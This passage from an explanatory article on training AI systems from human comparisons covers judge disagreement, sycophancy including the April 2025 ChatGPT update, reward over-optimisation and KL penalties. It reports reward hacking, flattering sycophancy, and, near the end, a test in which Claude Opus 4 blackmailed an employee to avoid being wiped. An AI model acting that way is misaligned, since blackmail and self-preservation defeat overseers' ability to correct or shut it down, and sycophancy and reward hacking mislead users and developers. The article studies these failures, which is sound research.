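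Judges were also more often correct when they were confident. In combined results from individuals and groups, 61.3% of all choices after a debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Designers could train only on the confident choices, much as the 2017 system left out pairs for which the judge answered "can't tell". At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the choices remained, so each usable comparison would require more than three times as much judging. Leaving out uncertain choices may also remove the questions on which the agent most needs correction.

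Earlier results on debate were mixed, according to the review by Carro and colleagues. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate also seems to require debaters that are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Results are less consistent when the judges are AI models than when they are people.

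### From better judgements to better agents

Most of these studies measure whether people choose the right answer, not whether an agent trained on their choices behaves better. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite work in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved that judge's accuracy in mathematics but learned to exploit its mistakes. An agent can therefore learn to exploit debate too, if winning the argument is easier than being right.

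*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight methods such as debate in production. Companies may use them without disclosing it, but there is no public evidence of how well they work at that scale.

Most of these methods, like DeepMind's proposal to train assistants for judges, split a hard question into easier ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of the easier questions will still require judgement, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether a future AI system is deceiving people. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each question correctly, but even experts who have seen all the evidence may disagree on questions like this one.

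## How consistent and unbiased are people's choices?

Judges also disagree on everyday questions, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, and they sometimes contradict their own earlier choices. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias that most judges share does not, and an agent can learn to exploit it.

### How often do judges agree?

In recent studies of AI-written text, two judges typically make the same choice 70–80% of the time. For *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written drama series, five people each compared 96 pairs of scenes, episodes or whole series. All five agreed on 54 pairs, four agreed on 20, and at most three agreed on the other 22. Two of these judges picked at random would agree about 77% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% on 300 samples.

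The largest recent set has 5,651 comparisons of AI-written research reports, each judged by three experts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. They agreed most about law and regulation and least about the arts and daily life. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen one of the three experts more than 85% of the time, because individual errors partly cancel out. The paper's practical upper limit of 71.4% for any model trained on these choices is therefore too low.

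Much of the disagreement between people is about whether either answer is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of chatbot answers. Their agreement was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after the researchers left out a sixth person who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, one person called a tie and another preferred one of the answers. This kind of disagreement does little harm, since a mixture of ties and choices teaches the reward model that one answer is slightly better.

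### The same person, asked twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions they themselves had once asked. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and falling to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but if people are this inconsistent, much of the disagreement between judges may not come from different values. The researchers then used only the strong preferences, which left 291 of 821 usable judgements.

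Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the reasons behind such changes. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, they found 44 cases where the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart out of 100. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion but had to answer. In another 14, the person seemed to form an opinion on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can look balanced at one time and evasive at another.

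These cases show why people are inconsistent, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also involve scores, and comparisons seem to be more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both by comparing items and by scoring them. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78–0.92 for comparisons and 0.71–0.87 for scores. One expert gave the highest or lowest possible score to 10% of the items and another to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because people don't have to decide what each score means.

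### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that a judge prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Their measure is regret, the reward lost by not making the best possible decisions. When every action has a certain outcome, the formula is:

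regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [R(σ) + V\*(end)]

Here R(σ) is the total reward during the clip. V\*(start) is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from the clip's starting situation, and V\*(end) is the same for its final situation. The predicted choice again follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the negative of the regret in place of the total reward.

In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. The other shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 50:

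| Clip | V\*(start) | Reward in the clip | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When the formula uses total rewards, it gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers the car about to crash, but when it uses regret, the judge is almost certain to prefer the car that escapes, as most people presumably would.

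To test which version fits real choices better, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret version typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and the total-reward version about 54%. Regret fits better, but neither version predicts individual choices well. Both versions led to nearly optimal driving when there were many comparisons, but the regret version did so more often when there were few.

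*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when judges choose by regret but designers assume they choose by total reward. The reward model then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, so the best action gets 0 and worse actions get negative values. An agent that maximises these values would still act well if the zero point were correct, but comparisons don't determine the zero point.

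Suppose the van should reach its destination quickly, and each step in the wrong direction has a regret of 2. If the reward model adds 3 to every step's score, a step towards the destination scores 3 and a step away scores 1. The van can then drive back and forth forever for an average of 2 points per step, whereas it would stop scoring points if it arrived. This loop resembles the one in CoastRunners, even though every judge chose sensibly. Knox and colleagues report that the standard version did "catastrophically poorly" in such tasks unless they corrected for this.

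A weakness of regret is that it assumes judges can recognise the best decision. But in one respect it is better suited than reward to preventing surprising actions. Judges who look at decisions will mark down a reckless action that happened to turn out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket, whereas those who look only at rewards will prefer it.

### Changing the question or training the judge

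Designers can make total reward and regret agree by showing judges complete runs. If both runs start in the same place and continue to the end of the task, and actions have deterministic outcomes, the run with the higher total reward also has the lower regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used complete runs in their work on repairing rewards, partly to avoid errors from modelling the judge incorrectly, though their judge was simulated.

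Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how real people choose in the delivery game and similar grid worlds. In one experiment, with nine people in each group, they changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved choices towards regret, but not significantly. When they added tunnels with random exits to the game, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes had the unintended effect of moving choices significantly towards regret.

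Training had a stronger effect. Groups of ten people learned to calculate either total reward or regret and practised with feedback, and both groups' choices moved significantly closer to the measure they had learned. However, following the assumed measure more closely does not help if the measure itself is flawed. Rewards learned from the group trained on total reward led to comparatively poor driving, which the researchers attribute to information that total reward leaves out.

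In another test, people trained in one game made comparisons in a different one. Training on total reward still affected their choices, but training on regret did not, and people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. Even so, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted total reward. It may therefore be easier to change the formula used to model people's choices than to train people to choose differently.

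### One reward for people who want different things

Careful, consistent judges can still want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. They prove that when there is hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the alternatives.

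Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Low-income students need to know about the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid, while richer students would rather read about something else. Suppose that 80% of the judges are richer students, who lose 1 point if an answer discusses the grant, and 20% are low-income students, who gain 20 points. Discussing the grant is then worth an average of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

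Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from a population's comparisons alone, however many are collected, because a choice does not show how much the judge cares. They also note that judges may be able to get more of what they want under Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

One partial remedy for disagreement between judges is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide when judges disagree in ways that the answer does not explain. The agent can then act cautiously by maximising the score that only 1% of the predicted scores fall below.

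They tested this on human comparisons collected by Anthropic, the company that develops the chatbot Claude. Some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model could not see which instruction a judge had followed. The researchers then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, on prompts designed to trick chatbots:

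| Comparisons used | Score used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score roughly halved the standard model's error rate on harmful answers but slightly reduced helpfulness. These results are for reward models, not chatbots trained with them. A cautious score protects people from answers they strongly dislike, but it doesn't give a minority the answers it needs. In the example above, the chatbot would still leave out the grant information, because its lowest value is −1, from the richer students.

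### Several reward models

Another remedy is to train separate reward models for different kinds of people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with robots such as exoskeletons, which help people walk. Users may want different gaits, but each gives too little feedback to train a personal reward model, and the makers of a medical device would have to test every version. The paper's method, PREC, therefore sorts users into a small number of groups.

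PREC first trains a neural network to predict a robot's next movements from all users' recordings, without using their preference labels. It then builds a few reward models on this network and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's labels. Each reward model trains mainly on its own users' labels, with a small weight on everyone else's to avoid overfitting to a small group. PREC repeats the assignment and training, then trains one policy per group.

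The tests used only simulated users, 30 for each of four simulated robots, and each user labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad instead of comparing them. With three or five groups, PREC's policies satisfied users better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user, both on average and among the worst-served 30%. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

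For the four-legged Ant, the worst-served users still scored only about 0.17 out of 1, while the average for all users was 0.47. The simulated users also had fixed tastes, such as a preference for stability over speed. Real people who change their minds within three days would be harder to sort, and Kim and colleagues have yet to test PREC with them.

### Errors that lean one way

Separate reward models don't help when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula treats mistakes as random, so they favour neither behaviour in the long run. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful requests to a chatbot are, the less consistent half of the judges gave harm scores about 13 points lower, out of 100, than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent judges changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the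 requests.

This pattern may come partly from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent judges would produce a better reward model. But if careless scoring tends to make harmful requests look acceptable, collecting more such scores would not correct the error.

The best-documented shared bias is a liking for agreement and praise. It leads chatbots to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found this behaviour in five leading chatbots. For example, they rated a text more favourably if the user claimed to have written it, and gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?"

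Sharma and colleagues examined the human comparisons used to train AI systems. Judges were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. This can happen even when the judge could have checked the facts, because agreement can be pleasant.

Training can amplify a slight bias in the judges' choices. Suppose judges choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will score the flattering answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1), or about 58. A model that flattered half the time before training would then do so 98% of the time. Shapira, Benade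 and Procaccia analysed this amplification in 2026 and derived a correction that subtracts reward for unwarranted agreement.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users reported that the model praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

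OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, this "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's tests before release had not measured sycophancy adequately, and it released the update although some internal testers had raised concerns about the model's behaviour.

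This surprising behaviour appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it came from human approval, not from a written reward. A thumbs-up records whether one person liked one answer at that moment. The person sees no alternative and may not yet know whether the advice was good. The explanation is OpenAI's own diagnosis, so it can't show how much of the change the ratings alone caused. Some testers had noticed the problem before the release, but OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than the other evidence.

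Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2026 that chatbots can also become more sycophantic when they adapt to individual users over repeated sessions. But people don't always prefer answers tailored to them. In the experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred an answer that drew on their personal information 39% of the time and an answer without it 42% of the time. When the chatbot was told to use the information as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. AI judges chose the personalised answers considerably more often than the users did, so replacing human judges with AI models could add a bias towards tailoring that users do not share.

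In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained models on artificial examples in which the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion. The models became less sycophantic on new prompts, with no loss on general benchmarks. However, designers can only use this method on biases they know about, and they have to write new examples for each one.

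## What happens when an agent is trained hard against the learned reward?

Even if judges were consistent and unbiased, a reward model fitted to a few thousand of their choices would contain mistakes, and the agent tends to find them during training. At first, scores rise mostly because the agent behaves better. Later, the easiest way to score higher may be to exploit a mistake, and the score then keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes it to strong training pushing the agent towards outputs that were rare in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

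### The rise and fall of real quality

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that compared pairs of answers written by a language model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices, then trained a language model against each of them. They treated the large model's scores as the true quality of the answers, which let them track quality throughout training.

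They measured how far training had moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average of ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the answers that the trained policy gives, where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting model. It is 0 if nothing has changed. They also tested best-of-n, in which the model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. With *d* = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gain in real quality, *R*:

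reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d)

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

The constant *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when *d* is 4.5 (a KL of 20). It falls to zero when *d* reaches 12.2 (a KL of 148), and any further training leaves the policy worse than the starting model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

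Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. If *b* fell from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example, the peak would rise from 1.79 to 2.24, and training could safely go further. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The larger policy did not over-optimise more than the smaller one, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, more capable agents often did worse under a faulty written reward. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

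The study leaves out the judge's own mistakes, such as taking a hovering robot hand for a grasping one.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors alone would make training less efficient but would not make the agent worse. If the learned score is real quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores one point higher is half a point better on average. Choosing higher-scoring answers would therefore always improve expected quality a little. Gao and colleagues show this mathematically and conclude that their falling curves must have another cause.

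They mainly blame answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length. Training then produces answers far longer than any the judge saw. At some point extra length stops helping, but the reward model still rewards it.

Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices as a proxy for real quality and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The policy's implied reward can be wrong about unfamiliar answers, just as a separate reward model can.

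### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in real quality:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here *K* is the KL that designers allow, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and *p* is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If *K* is small, the policy can't make full use of the information in the comparisons. If *M* is small, increasing *K* can't raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

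In the most favourable case (*p* = 1), 600 comparisons limit the gain to 3.8σ and 300,000 limit it to 5.2σ. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a simulated judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As *M* rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable quality grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), even when random noise flipped about a third of the judge's choices. Curves proportional to *M* or √M fitted the results much worse, but one proportional to ln M fitted almost as well. The tests involved no people, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

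Recent reward models still make many errors that an agent can exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. The flaws include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument and polished nonsense. On the pairs held back for testing, eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. One model with 3 billion parameters did so only 21% of the time when the flaw was a missing caveat. Larger models were not always more accurate, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse overall than two others with 3 and 8 billion. The pairs were meant to fool reward models, so these figures overstate the error rate on ordinary answers, but training pushes an agent towards exactly such cases.

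### The penalty for drifting

The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the standard formula for the reward that the learning algorithm then receives:

reward = r̂(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Each part has its own job:

- **r̂(x, y)** is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. On its own, it would favour whichever answer scores highest, however strange.
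- **ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )** is 0 if the answer is as likely as it was at the start, 0.69 if it has become twice as likely, and 4.6 if it has become a hundred times as likely. It is negative for answers that have become rarer, which works as a bonus and discourages the policy from giving the same answer every time.
- **β** sets the price of drifting. A high β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a low one lets it chase the score.

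The penalty, averaged over the policy's answers, equals β times the KL divergence. The best policy under this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r̂/β).

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A sound answer is worth 2 points and a weak one 0, and the reward model scores both correctly. A third answer is worth −4, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 6. The table shows the best policy for three strengths of the penalty:

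| Policy | Sound answer | Weak answer | Overrated answer | Average learned score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| β = 2 | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1.1% | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| β = 1 | 80.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.13 | 1.26 |
| β = 0.5 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 85.4% | 5.41 | −3.13 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned score rises steadily, while real value rises and then collapses. At β = 1, the overrated answer is 88 times as likely as at the start. The penalty for that increase is ln 88, or about 4.5 points, which leaves 1.5 of the answer's learned score of 6. The sound answer has a penalty of about 0.5 and is also left with 1.5, so the policy gains nothing by shifting more probability from one to the other. Without any penalty, the best policy would always give the overrated answer.

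### What the penalty costs, and when it fails

A strong penalty also limits improvement. At β = 10, the average real value in the example is 1.09, compared with 1.40 at β = 2. In practice, designers don't see the last column, so they can't use it to pick the best row.

The penalty is the same for an unusual but excellent choice, like AlphaGo's Move 37, as for an equally unusual but terrible one. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the policy can never give an answer to which the starting model assigns a probability of zero.

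*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which deals with automatic checks, explains that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty can keep reward hacking rare only if the starting model rarely does it and the allowed drift is small. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Real quality depended on how far the policy had drifted, and the penalty did not improve it for a given amount of drift. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

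*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing the reward. The paper also notes that some large training runs now omit the penalty, including one that used rule-based rewards to improve reasoning.

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model mistakenly gives a few answers enormous scores. Suppose the starting model gives a bizarre answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08, so even at β = 10 the penalty is less than 1 point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when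 the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the theorem is mainly a warning about future reward models. But light tails don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. In the three-answer example, real value collapsed even though no score was above 6.

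Designers can also change the anchor during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes runs in which the current policy periodically replaced the starting model in the formula, which gave better results than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. The paper suggests that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has worked well. But resets also allow the policy to drift much further in total, and if it has already learned an exploit, the reset makes the exploit part of the new anchor.

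### How rarely is a proxy safe to optimise?

A designer might hope that enough comparisons would make the reward model safe to maximise without any such limits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost never guaranteed. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

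where *J* is a policy's average total reward. Changing from π to π′ then looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth 1 point to the owner instead of 2. The proxy is therefore hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

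That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, it earns 1.5 true points and 0.5 proxy points. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 of each, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues show that this is the general rule. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equally good. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the weights in two rewards differ enough to change how any policies rank, some small change in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. Safe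 and useful proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because their behaviour can vary continuously.

So no realistic number of comparisons can guarantee safety, because the reward model would have to rank every policy perfectly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend training in a controlled setting and checking the resulting policy before use. They also say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the agent would never find the policies concerned. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change.

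*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and hacking occurs if maximising the proxy produces a policy that is worse than the reference under the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this definition in their theory of reward repair. It ignores harmless disagreements between the rewards, but even a strongly correlated proxy can still be hacked.

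### Accurate on its data, wrong for the policy

In the three-answer example, the learned scores and the real values have a correlation of 0.95 for answers from the starting model. The reward model would correctly rank more than 99% of random pairs of different answers from that model, because the overrated answer hardly ever appears. Yet the policy trained with β = 0.5 gives that answer 85% of the time.

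If the overrated answer were rarer, the test result would be even better, but the reward would still not be safe to maximise. With no penalty, the best policy would still always give that answer. Average accuracy measures how well the reward model judges the old policy's behaviour, but training produces a new policy whose behaviour depends on the reward model's largest errors.

According to Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the reward that best fits the comparisons can fail, even though the estimated reward gets closer to the true reward as comparisons accumulate. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well enough. This supports giving lower rewards to answers for which there is little evidence, but someone must still collect comparisons of good behaviour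 for the agent to learn it.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall, and bounds how much reward the agent may lose by stopping early.

### Old reward models and new agents

An agent trained against a frozen reward model has as long as it needs to find the model's errors. In three Atari games, this let agents exploit reward models that had worked well while human comparisons continued. Ibarz and colleagues compare continued judging to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples chosen to fool it, except that here the agent supplies the examples.

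A reward model can also work poorly when it is reused to train a new agent, because the new agent starts out clumsy, while most of the comparisons may come from an agent that was already skilled. McKinney and colleagues tested this with the simulated robot HalfCheetah by varying how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With longer training between rounds, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward model ran worse.

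A reward model was less useful for training other agents when the first agent looked better. In the runs with the most training, nearly all the comparisons showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to tell good running from slightly better running but not how to guide an agent from falling over to running.

They also built a small grid world with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely went outside, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any square inside. Some new agents trained on these models went to those squares and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. The models' rewards for the outer room differed, so averaging made the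 highest ones less extreme.

These tasks are simple and the judge is simulated. Training the first agent for longer did not cause noticeably more failures in the grid world.

### Asking again during training

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict how much it would help to collect new comparisons during training. If *k* rounds of comparisons divide the same total distance *d* equally, the gain is b × d × ln k higher than with one round. In the earlier example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, one round gains nothing at *d* = 12.2, while four rounds would gain 6.8. The prediction assumes that every round works as well as the first.

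Wolf and colleagues measured the effect over four rounds, using a simulated judge and small language models. Each round added 1,000 comparisons of answers from the latest policy. After one round, real quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, quality stayed well above that collapsed level, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

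Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best. A model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so the benefit came partly from asking about the agent's current behaviour, not just from having more data.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a new reward model. To remove an exploit, designers may therefore have to discard the policy that learned it as well as correct the reward.

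### Using disagreement as a warning

Designers can make the agent cautious where several reward models disagree. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one at 6, 1 and −1. Both answers average 2, so an agent that maximises the average has no reason to prefer the ordinary one. An agent that maximises the lowest score chooses the ordinary answer, because its lowest score is 1.9 and the strange answer's is −1. Designers can also subtract a penalty from the average that grows with the disagreement.

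*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared averaging with the two cautious methods, using a simulated judge. With best-of-n, the cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when a quarter of the judge's choices were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty. Several full reward models take a lot of computation, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar results from one network with three separate output layers.

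In the four-round tests by Wolf and colleagues, combining reward models from successive rounds helped little when the models had 70 million parameters. When they had 160 million, it worked almost as well as pooling all the comparisons.

The largest reported reduction in reward hacking, 93.6%, comes from simpler tasks such as small decision problems and simulated robot control. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, achieved it by reducing the reward where value estimates or human judgements disagreed. This was the best result among several comparisons, and it may not carry over to language models.

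*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that very conservative training on stored data made reasoning models more prone to reward hacking when they later trained on their own new answers. In that later training, the models were maximising the average score from several reward models, and they quickly found answers that some of the reward models overrated but others did not.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even ensembles whose members had different initial training do not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members share some errors.

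Designers can repair a shared error once they know about it. Liu and colleagues took examples in which a reward model had preferred a flawed answer, found the internal signals that distinguished flawed answers from sound ones, and removed their influence on the score. The repaired reward models preferred the sound answer 21.1 percentage points more often on the kinds of flaw they targeted. Liu and colleagues did not train policies on the repaired models. The method also requires examples of each exploit it removes.

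## Does the training hold in situations nobody compared?

Judges can't compare everything an agent will do. A company that sells a general-purpose agent collects comparisons for some kinds of task, and its customers then use the agent for others. The agent's behaviour on those other tasks depends on how its training carries over. Sometimes the training has too little effect on them, and sometimes it has an effect nobody wanted.

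### Chat training and agents with tools

In 2025 Anthropic tested language models from many developers in fictional workplaces. In one test, an agent handling a company's email learned that an employee was having an affair and was about to wipe the agent. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

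Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. They considered three explanations:

- The alignment training, which was meant to make Claude helpful and harmless, had accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
- Training on other skills had carried over badly.
- The alignment training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AI.

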